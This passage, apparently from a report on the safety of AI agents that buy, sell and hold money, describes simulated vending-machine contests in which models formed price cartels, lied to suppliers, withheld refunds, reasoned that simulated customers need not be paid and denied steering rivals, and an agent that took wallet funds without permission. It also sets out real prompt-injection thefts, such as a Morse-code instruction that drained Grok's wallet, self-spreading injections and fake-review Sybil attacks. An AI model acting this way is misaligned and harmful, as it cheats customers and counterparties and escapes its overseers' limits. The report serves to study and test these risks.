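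The agent under test may also be the one causing the loss. A shop's agent that fixes prices or withholds refunds makes money for the shop, so it would score well on a test that counts only the shop's money.

### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $6. Every day, 100 buyers want one kettle each. They go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Each shop has its own agent that sets its price.

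| Price at shop A | Price at shop B | A's daily profit | B's daily profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $7 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| $10 | $10 | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| $10 | $9 | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| $9 | $9 | $150 | $150 | $300 |

When both shops raise their price from $7 to $10, their total profit rises from 100 × ($7 − $6) = $100 to 100 × ($10 − $6) = $400. The extra $300 comes from the buyers, who each pay $3 more for the same kettle.

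An agent that expects a rival to match its price cuts quickly does better by keeping its price high, which weakens the competition that should bring prices down. Shop B, for example, earns $200 a day at a price of $10 and can earn $300 by cutting its price to $9. But if shop A matches the cut the next day, B earns only $150 a day from then on. Losing $50 a day cancels out the $100 gain in two days.

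Two shops can coordinate prices without discussing them. Shop A's agent posts a price of $10 on a public website. Shop B's agent reads it, as any competitor may, and posts the same price. Shop A then promises its customers that it will match any lower price. This is a common offer, but B can also infer from it that cutting its own price would be unprofitable. None of these messages contains a lie or a proposal to fix prices, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find no broken rule.

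Tests of individual agents would miss the problem too. A buyer's agent with a $12 limit finds both sellers charging $10 and buys a good kettle within its budget. A seller's agent tested against a rival that always charges $7 has to charge about $7. The higher price appears only when two sellers' agents repeatedly respond to each other's prices.

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms, which don't use language models, can raise prices. Language models can also propose a cartel in plain English, which may make collusion easier to start but also leaves evidence.

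The example is greatly simplified. A third shop charging $8 would take all the buyers, and some people would refuse to pay $10. But cartels still formed in the best experiments on this question, which had three sellers.

### Price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gives AI agents simulated businesses to run. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. For a simulated year, it finds wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to overcharge it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year.

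In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in the simulation. In May, Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models had, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

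The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games from June between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games are few, Andon Labs also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even that is fairly weak evidence that the two models differ. If they were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about one time in ten.

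In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Asking the model only whether price-fixing is wrong would have missed this behavior, because it would have answered correctly.

Claude Opus 5 went further in the next round, proposing or joining cartels in all six games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it. It later proposed minimum prices anyway, or suggested dividing the products among the sellers. Dividing products removes competition even if no one mentions a price, because the only seller of cola at a location can charge more without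 being undercut.

These cartels were not very stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic counted 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Breaking a truce is dishonest towards the rival but good for customers. In the kettle example, a shop that secretly cuts its price from $10 to $9 saves buyers $100 a day.

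The newest results are much better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four Arena games from September in which none of the three models colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 had plenty of opportunities, since it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. With only four games, the true rate of collusion could still be as high as about 53% of games, at the 95% confidence level. The same calculation gives a rate of at least 61% for Opus 5, so the change from one model to the next is probably real. It is less clear that the improvement will last, given what happened between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

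All these cartels were simulated, and no well-documented case has yet emerged of language-model agents fixing prices in a real market. In one of the nearest real trials, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. In another, described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices for seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. One agent or team managed all the machines at each location, so the agents apparently had no rival there to collude with.

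### Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds

The same models that refused to form cartels in September lied to their suppliers. Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a can of soda, when it was really paying $1.35. It had asked the current supplier for the $1.00 price and been refused. The new supplier matched the false quote. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as months of past prices from a distributor it had used for about three weeks.

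It is debatable whether inventing a rival offer goes beyond hard bargaining, but other conduct clearly does. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its own notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

Customers lost money as well. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over its six Arena games, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails saved money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, about $109 a game, and still won. That amount per game is small compared with the $9,619 it averages when it runs a machine alone.

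#### What a profit score would reward

The table lists each model's average balance after a year without rivals, and the behavior that Andon Labs or TechRepublic reports from either version of the simulation.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, joined cartels, ignored refund requests |
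| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

The model that earned the most was also the honest one, so an agent doesn't have to cheat to do well here. But a company choosing between Astra and GPT-6 Sol couldn't tell from these balances which of them lies. The balances differ by about $1,100, which is roughly the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Astra.

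A profit score also rewards misconduct whenever it is profitable. Each refund an agent withholds raises its balance by the full amount. In the kettle example, an agent that helps hold the price at $10 earns $200 a day, four times as much as one that competes at $7. A developer who selected or trained agents on that score would be rewarding collusion. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers might deter a real company, but they affect the score only if the tester includes them. Measuring attacks in money, as recommended earlier, works when the agent is the victim, but when the agent may be the wrongdoer, the tester also has to count what its counterparties and customers lose.

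Oversight in the Opus 5 games was weak by design. The agents could email management to report problems, but they always got the same automatic reply saying the report "may or may not be acted upon". TechRepublic suggests writing limits on conduct into an agent's instructions. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. But coercion differs from price-fixing, and Fable 5 formed cartels even though it could identify the practice as illegal, so an instruction may help but not be enough.

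The models may misbehave in these tests because they detect that the other parties are simulated, so the results may not carry over to real use. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Such a model might treat real customers better, but it might also behave worse in real use than in a test that appears to be monitored. An agent that trades with strangers by email will often have no reliable way to tell a real supplier from a simulated one.

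### Herding

Agents can also cause trouble by making the same mistake at the same time. When many agents run on one model and read the same pages, they are likely to choose the same product or sell the same stock. Economists call this herding when people do it by copying each other, but agents that share a model can do it without copying.

Suppose 1,000 agents are shopping for kettles and each has a 10% chance of picking a bad one. On average, 100 of them choose badly, however alike they are. What changes is how far a given day can stray from that average. If *n* is the number of agents, *p* the chance of a mistake and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, the standard deviation of the number of bad purchases is

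√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

| Correlation between agents | Average number of bad purchases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 134 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 300 |

More than 130 bad purchases in a day would be very rare if the agents were independent. If they are identical, one day in ten has 1,000 bad purchases and the rest have none, so a company that had set aside enough money for 130 refunds would be far short on that day. Testing one agent at a time, on a fresh page each time, yields a 10% rate of bad purchases in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

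Visa's shopping benchmark provides some indirect evidence that copies of a model fail together. When a model tried the same task in three separate runs, much like three customers using the same agent, its passes and failures clustered.

A model update can also change the choices of many agents at once. A new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, began to favour the top row of the mock shop instead of the bottom row. If most shoppers used that model, sellers in the bottom row would suddenly lose sales without having changed anything. One model could plausibly become that widely used, since Muse already places a large share of agent orders.

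Financial markets could suffer more than shops, because the trades themselves move the price. At the rate in the earlier experiment with false news, a thousand misled agents would place about $16 million of trades in the same direction. If those trades pushed the price down, other agents could read the fall as bad news and sell too. Mao and colleagues also warn that a failure in one part of the system could cascade. Market-wide herding by language-model agents is still a prediction. Agents do share the habits that could cause it, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be among actual shoppers or traders.

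### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An attacker can plant text that instructs an agent to copy it into its own messages. A supplier's agent that reads this text might send it to every shop it deals with, and the shops' agents might then send it to other suppliers. The attacker needs to reach only one agent directly. Agents may also trust the later messages more than a stranger's web page, because they come from known trading partners.

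Whether the instructions spread depends on two numbers. If each affected agent writes to *m* others, and each recipient has a probability *q* of obeying and passing the text on, the average number of newly affected agents is

*R* = *m* × *q*

Epidemiologists use the same calculation for disease. When *R* is below 1, the chain reaches 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) agents on average, including the first, before dying out. When *R* is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it runs out of new agents to reach. The table's values of *q* come from the single-attempt success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark, given earlier in the attacker's arithmetic.

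| Model and success rate | 20 contacts | 100 contacts | 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% | 0.62 | 3.1 | 31 |

An agent with a 0.5% failure rate would be fairly safe in a small trading group but could help start an epidemic in a large marketplace. Testing that agent alone would measure *q* but not *m*. The values of *R* are only illustrations, because the benchmark's attackers did not ask agents to pass anything on. Getting an agent to obey an instruction and also repeat it is harder than getting it only to obey, which would make *q* lower, but trust between regular partners could make it higher.

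OpenAI's message-board test comes closest to measuring one step of such a chain. GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions in the test 52% of the time, and at that rate two contacts per agent would bring *R* above 1. GPT-6 Astra never followed them, which would stop the chain at once. But the test ended with the first agent, so it doesn't show whether anything would have spread to a second.

An agent with long-term memory could also store a self-spreading instruction and pass it on weeks later, after the marketplace had removed the original. Such spread remains theoretical for agents that trade. Tests of single agents support each step, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of the full chain in a market, and there are no known cases in a real market.

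### False identities and borrowed reputations

An agent deciding whether to trust a stranger can look at the stranger's record of past deals. A dishonest seller can fake that record by opening many accounts and trading between them, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The fake deals can be technically perfect, with payment, delivery, valid signatures and a five-star review.

New standards for trade between agents could make such records more valuable. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposal from March 2026 for deals on the Ethereum blockchain. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, who judges the work. The proposal connects to another standard, ERC-8004, so that agents can carry their reputation from one platform to the next. Both honest and dishonest agents would then avoid having to start from nothing on each platform. ERC-8004 includes identity checks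 for agents, but these would help against a Sybil attack only if they revealed that the client, the provider and the evaluator all belonged to the same person.

The attack costs little because the money returns to its owner. If the attacker makes *n* fake sales at a price *v*, pays the platform a share *f* of each sale and spends *i* on each false identity, the total cost is

*n* × (*v* × *f* + *i*)

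Suppose an attacker creates 100 fake customers, and each buys a $5 report from the attacker's own shop. If the platform charges 2% and a new account costs five cents, the attacker spends $15 to get 100 excellent reviews. One real customer who then pays $450 for a laptop that never arrives would bring in thirty times that amount. If each identity cost $10 to establish, the reviews would cost $1,010, and the attacker would have to cheat at least three customers to make a profit. Honest newcomers would also have to pay the $10, but only once each.

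The earlier experiments with star ratings and invented reviews showed that agents respond to reputation. But they tested only the effects of a false reputation that already existed. They did not have agents create the accounts and build the reputation through fake trades, so the cost and success rate of the whole attack are still unknown when both sides are AI agents. Human sellers have long used fake reviews in online shops, and there is little reason to expect that markets of AI agents will avoid the problem.

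ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 were still drafts with limited use in early 2026, so their designers have time to make false identities more expensive. A platform could also check its own records for the pattern. A hundred customers who buy only from one seller, all with money from the same account, would be hard to explain innocently, even though each purchase would pass inspection on its own.

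## What has gone wrong in real use, and who bears the loss?

Confirmed losses from AI agents that handle money are still rare, and the clearest are thefts of cryptocurrency. Most of the other public cases are flaws that researchers found before any known theft, or mistakes that may not have cost anything in the end.

### The known cases

#### Thefts of cryptocurrency

Bankr is a trading service that carries out instructions in ordinary language. It creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an X account and so had a wallet. In May 2026, an attacker took a large sum from Grok's wallet without having its secret key.

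According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital membership token that unlocked wider transfer rights, then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message. Grok posted the translation, an instruction for Bankr's agent to send tokens to the attacker, and the agent carried it out as if it came from the wallet's owner. BeInCrypto values the tokens at about $150,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* values them at about $200,000.

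Bankr's developer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the recovery depended on negotiation after the theft rather than on limits set beforehand. Bankr had once blocked its agent from acting on Grok's posts to prevent this kind of attack, but left the block out of the agent's latest version, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Rerunning an old injection test after the update would probably have revealed that the block was missing.

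On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets, and promised to refund every loss. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 each. The cause is less clear this time, and the agent's part in the loss is unconfirmed. The founder of the security company SlowMist blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent, but one victim suspected that the attacker had obtained private keys, and Bankr raised the possibility of malware.

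A third theft happened during an experiment. Some developers connect their agents to a language model through a router, a third-party service that relays messages and can alter them. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances) describes a University of California study of 428 routers. Nine of them, about 2%, inserted malicious code into the agent's actions, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet. Even if a model resists every planted instruction, its user could still lose money this way, because the router can change the model's output before it reaches the agent.

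#### Mistakes without an attacker

Sebastian Heyneman, a San Francisco start-up founder, asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it arranged one for a $30,000 fee that he couldn't afford. CBS News, which takes the story from the New York Times, documents the mistake but doesn't report that he paid, so a loss isn't confirmed. Andrew Lee, who founded the company behind the agent, said such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. A spending limit on Heyneman's card might not have helped, because an agent can commit its user to a fee by email without making a payment.

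In another case, a trading bot apparently transferred $250,000 instead of a small tip, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

OpenAI has disclosed a case in which the agent itself took funds. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal research model was testing a trading app in June and couldn't get the free tokens it needed, so it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens were from a test network and had little real value, and no customer lost money.

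#### Flaws found by researchers and vendors

Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Mac security, found a serious flaw in Meta's Muse in September 2026. Muse sent spoken commands to Meta's servers, and a hidden setting in the Mac app controlled where they went. Any program running under the user's account could change that setting and receive both the commands and the key that proved they came from the user. An attacker with the key could use every permission the user had given Muse. In demonstrations, Wardle took photos and planted malicious files this way, and an attacker could presumably have placed orders too.

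Meta had not fixed the flaw when *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported it on 22 September. The company released an emergency update soon afterwards, according to NTV's *Meta’nın yapay zeka asistanında kritik açık* (2026). Meta argued that the risk was limited because the attacker first needed malicious code on the user's computer. That is a fair point, but computers do get infected, and an agent with a payment card makes an infected computer more profitable for the attacker.

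A second Muse flaw could have exposed the cloud computer that holds a user's emails and files. An outside researcher reported it to Meta privately, and the public learned of it only because The Information obtained an internal report, according to The Straits Times (*Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*).

Rein Security says it found a five-stage attack on a large retailer's shopping assistant. The attack began with the product comparison feature, which could fetch outside web pages and so take in planted instructions. The app's search box also had weaker filters than its chat window. The researchers say they used these weaknesses to extract the assistant's internal instructions and eventually run their own code on its backend. They also found mapping-service keys in the app's traffic. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant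 Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* adds that Rein told the retailer about the flaws on 13 March 2026 and considered them still unfixed on 16 July. Rein hasn't named the retailer, so outsiders can't check any of this, and its report recommends closer monitoring of agents, which could benefit Rein's security business.

Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, found websites impersonating well-known British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations, according to The Green Sheet. A user's agent could follow such a recommendation and pay a thief without anyone attacking the agent directly.

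| Case | Known loss | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet at Bankr | $150,000 to $200,000, of which 80% came back | Confirmed loss |
| 14 Bankr wallets | Total unconfirmed, refund promised | Confirmed loss, cause disputed |
| Malicious routers | Cryptocurrency from one researcher's wallet | Shown by researchers |
| Trading bot's tip | $250,000 | Press report of a loss |
| Davos speaking slot | A $30,000 commitment | Press report, payment unconfirmed |
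| Muse on Mac computers | None known | Shown by a researcher, since fixed |
| Muse's cloud computers | None known | Press report of a researcher's finding |
| Unnamed retailer's assistant | None known | Vendor claim |
| Fake shops in ChatGPT's results | None known | Vendor claim |

#### Why the list may be too short

None of these cases involves a dishonest seller using a listing or negotiation to overcharge a shopping agent, although many of the experiments measured that loss. Perhaps this has rarely happened. NDTV Profit cites a Bain estimate that agents make 0.4% of purchases worldwide, worth 0.2% of total value, and most agents still ask before they pay.

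But public losses are not a fair sample. Anyone can see a large blockchain transfer, but a card purchase is private, and the buyer may not know that she overpaid. A shop or bank that quietly refunds a customer has no reason to publicize it. Companies also investigate more incidents than they disclose. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* cites an Axios report that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of security incidents in September, though most may have nothing to do with money. The short list of public losses is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe, but it isn't evidence of large hidden losses either.

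### Who pays when an agent buys wrongly?

Who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. A cardholder has agreed to nothing when a thief uses her stolen card number. But if she tells an agent to buy one pair of headphones and it buys two, she has authorised the agent, though not the result.

#### The United States

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The rule for debit cards and bank transfers is tougher on people who share access. If a customer gives someone else her card or login, the payments that person makes count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them.

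Congress wrote these laws for human helpers, so whether they apply to AI agents is open to argument. According to KSL, banks already say that a purchase may be the customer's responsibility if she authorised the agent and it misunderstood her. Kiplinger compares the agent to someone who borrows your card and buys the wrong thing.

It is hardest to decide who bears the loss when an agent is hijacked, because a thief planted the instructions to pay but the agent had permission to make the payment. A banking source quoted in Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cautioned that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer handed over their login. If banks and courts extend that view to hijacked agents, victims of prompt injection would have less protection than victims of card theft.

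#### The United Kingdom

British banks must normally refund a payment the customer did not authorise. Payment rules also require active consent at the point of sale. Downes, explaining the law for the consumer group Which? in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, gives this as the main reason fully autonomous agents were not readily available in Britain at the time. Muse, which reached Britain on 24 November 2026, asks users to approve each purchase. This protects them from surprises, but Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) notes that a user who approves a wrong order may find it harder to blame anyone else.

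British buyers have a second protection, Section 75. For goods costing between £100 and £30,000, it makes the credit card company jointly responsible if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods. It usually requires a direct link between the cardholder, the card company and the seller, and an intermediary can break that link. Which? has said it isn't yet known whether Section 75 would cover purchases made through an AI platform.

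The UK consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says that a retailer is responsible for its own AI agent even if another company built it, and can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. That rule doesn't cover a shopper's own agent. The CMA made Meta promise "reasonable skill and care" in its UK terms for Muse, which may give users a claim against Meta if the agent falls short of that standard. The same terms warn that Muse can be inaccurate, so a wrong purchase alone would probably not prove that it did.

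The table applies these general rules to five cases. Courts could take a different view of some of them.

| What happened | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card number | Unauthorised, so the buyer owes at most $50 | Unauthorised, so the bank normally refunds her |
| Planted instructions make the agent pay a thief | Unsettled | Unsettled, and harder to dispute if she approved the payment |
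| The agent buys two pairs instead of one | Probably authorised, so she depends on the shop's returns policy | Probably authorised, but she can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery |
| A false claim leads the agent to a poor product | Authorised, so she needs a case against the seller | Authorised, but Section 75 may let her claim from the card company |
| The parcel never arrives | She can dispute the charge | Section 75 or the card network's dispute process, if they apply |

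#### What companies promise

Some companies' terms assign responsibility to the customer. Target's terms treat anything its shopping agent buys as authorised by the customer, though its usual returns policy still applies, according to Thubron in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. Best Buy's terms also make customers responsible for what their agents do.

American Express, by contrast, promises to protect eligible customers from "charges related to AI agent error" when they use specified agents, whose identity it checks at the time of purchase. Kiplinger calls it the only credit card provider with such cover. The payment company Stripe protects certain purchases through its Link wallet. Meta offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and some other problems.

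These promises help most when something visible goes wrong. If an agent buys poor headphones because of a false claim about audio experts, American Express would have to decide whether that was the agent's error or the seller's lie. The customer would also have to notice the problem and explain what she had asked for. ConsumerAffairs advises keeping the agent's instructions, spending limits and approvals as evidence, and a signed mandate could serve the same purpose.

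### What six banks propose

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. It describes the current allocation of liability as unclear and inefficient, and dispute procedures as leaving out some of the parties involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). For example, when an agent buys the wrong item, a card dispute normally involves the buyer, the shop and their banks, but not the company that made the agent.

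The banks' principles cover five areas: transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The most important proposal for security is that liability should reflect where the risk or error entered the transaction. The banks also want auditable records of what the customer asked for and intended. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The group plans another paper on how to apply them, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

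It can be hard to tell where an error entered. In the headphones example, the seller lied, the agent believed the lie, and the user let the agent choose without a final check. A record of the purchase wouldn't show how to divide the $100 loss among them.

The paper also reflects the banks' own interests. They warn that agents may steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections, which would endanger customers and also take business from banks. They also warn that an agent may favour products that earn its developer a higher commission, a conflict of interest that no test against outside attackers would find. Making whoever caused an error liable for it would move some losses from banks to agent developers and merchants. Merchants fear having to give refunds for mistakes they couldn't control. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 finance and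 risk managers at online retailers and found that far more were attentive to agents than felt they had adequate standards or guidance.

### Why do retailers and banks block agents?

#### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 and had earlier stopped Grok's agent from placing orders. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had accessed customer accounts covertly, created security risks and ignored requests to stop.

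In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon after finding strong evidence that the company had broken a computer-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban on 4 August. Its main reason was that it was Perplexity's users who accessed Amazon's site, with the agent as their tool, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

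Comet can therefore shop on Amazon for now. But the appeal concerned only the temporary ban, and Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that the lawsuit continues in the lower court. Amazon was still pursuing it around Black Friday. The ruling also did not require Amazon to admit every agent.

The court's reasoning could also matter for liability. If a user's agent is legally just her tool when it enters a shop, a later court might also treat it as her tool when it buys the wrong thing. That would help agent companies by giving them access to shops and leaving users to bear the losses from agents' mistakes. But the court was interpreting a hacking law, not payment law.

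#### Banks

JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from logging in to retail customers' accounts. Agents can read some data, such as balances, through approved services but can't send money or pay bills. *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the bank also warned of a possible "transfer of liability" to customers who authorise outside agents. Citi similarly bans agent logins and payments, and Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents while it develops connections that let agents read accounts but not move money.

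Axios reported in October that some agents had apparently gone beyond their users' instructions inside bank accounts or had contacted call centres. Gulf News found no confirmed reports that customers had lost money as a result. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents although it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms, and Schwab's chief executive put blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. The banks seem to be acting as a precaution rather than in response to known losses.

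#### Security or business?

| Company | Security reason | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Agents that hide their identity inside customer accounts | Advertising that agents may ignore, and payment for access |
| JPMorgan Chase | Shared passwords and rogue agents | Deposits that agents could move to accounts with higher interest |
| Charles Schwab | Control over who logs in | Control over the customer's experience |

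Amazon's chief executive has said that the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms, which suggests that its motive for restricting them may be partly commercial. Payment to Amazon wouldn't in itself make an agent safer, although a contract could require safeguards. Perplexity argues that Amazon mainly wants shoppers to see its adverts.

JPMorgan's security argument is stronger, because an agent with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can. But bank shares came under pressure in September when investors worried that Muse could help people move money out of low-interest accounts. JPMorgan is also testing its own tool that moves customers' money to earn more interest. A policy of letting agents read an account but not make payments reduces the security risk and also keeps deposits where they are, so the policy alone doesn't show which reason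 matters more to the bank. A bank that cared only about security would publish the tests an outside agent had to pass and admit any agent that passed.

Some retailers restrict agents without banning them entirely. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy, while Walmart and Sephora admit only selected agents. A retailer can demand evidence of security before admitting an agent.

### Who has a reason to pay for testing?

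A company gains from a security test only to the extent that it would otherwise have paid for the losses. If a test costs *T* and prevents losses of *L*, a party that bears a share *s* of those losses saves money by paying for the test when

*s* × *L* > *T*

Suppose a popular agent has a million users. A $1 million test would prevent $4 million of losses, shared as follows.

| Who bears the losses | Share | Saving from the test |
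|---|---|---|
| Users | 60% | $2.4 million, or $2.40 each |
| Banks | 20% | $800,000 |
| Merchants | 10% | $400,000 |
| The agent's developer | 10% | $400,000 |

The test would save four times its cost, but no single company would save enough to justify paying for it. The users together would, but nobody will organise a million people to save $2.40 each. If the law or a contract moved half of the users' share of the losses to the developer, the developer would bear 40% of all losses and save $1.6 million by testing, which is more than the test costs.

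Terms like Target's shift losses towards users, who can't test the agent. American Express's promise raises its own share of the losses, which gives it a reason to demand good test results before adding an agent to its list. Meta's $1,000 cover should create a similar incentive within Meta. A widely reported theft could also damage a developer's reputation, which could cost it far more than the refunds.

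Even so, Meta turned down a suggestion by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, to test Muse together before its British launch. The refusal left British users without an independent test result, but it doesn't show that Meta tested too little. Meta may have run its own tests, and the FCA, which had heard of Meta's plans only the month before, says joint tests take weeks or months to plan. A different agent had just bought nine small pizzas in the FCA's test programme, under spending limits agreed with Lloyds Bank.

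Making developers pay for every loss would create other problems. Users might check less carefully, and some would blame the agent for purchases they regretted. A small developer might go bankrupt before it could refund a large theft. The banks' idea of matching liability to the source of the error would reduce these problems, but every dispute would then need an investigation, which could cost more than a small purchase such as a pair of headphones.

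Changing who is liable would not reduce overpayments that nobody reports, because the developer, the bank and the card company receive no claims for them and so save nothing by preventing them. These companies would have a reason to test for overpayment only if someone else published the prices that different agents pay, so that users could choose an agent that pays less.

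## What would an adequate test of a transacting agent cover?

Suppose a company with 40 staff lets an agent buy its supplies, from printer toner to spare motors. The agent may spend up to $500 per order, and a manager must approve anything larger. Before giving the agent a company card, the manager wants to know how much money it would lose to people trying to cheat it and how many good deals it would miss by being too careful.

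### What to test, and against whom

The test has to cover the whole agent, because the same model can be safer in one piece of software than in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked agents in simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. In the finance tasks, instructions planted by an outsider succeeded 40.4% of the time when GPT-5.2 ran in OpenAI's agent software, and 26.2% when it ran in OpenClaw. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, but a company that tested only the model would still miss this kind of difference.

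Testers should therefore record and fix five things:

- the exact version of the model, and its standing instructions
- every tool the agent can use, such as a browser, email and a price-comparison service
- its memory, filled with several months of past orders
- its credentials, meaning the logins, payment tokens and signing keys it holds
- the payment controls around it

AsiaOne's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* lists spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants as protections for purchases in ChatGPT. The main test should run the procurement agent with equivalent controls on. A second, simulated run without them would show how often the agent tries to break a limit and how much depends on the controls.

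The test also needs attackers, each with something to gain.

| Attacker | What it controls | How it profits |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Its listings, messages, invoices and deliveries | The company overpays or accepts poor goods |
| Page author | A review, price guide or forum post that the agent reads | The agent buys from a seller who pays the author |
| Rival agent | Its own bids and messages | It gets scarce stock, or learns what the company pays its suppliers |
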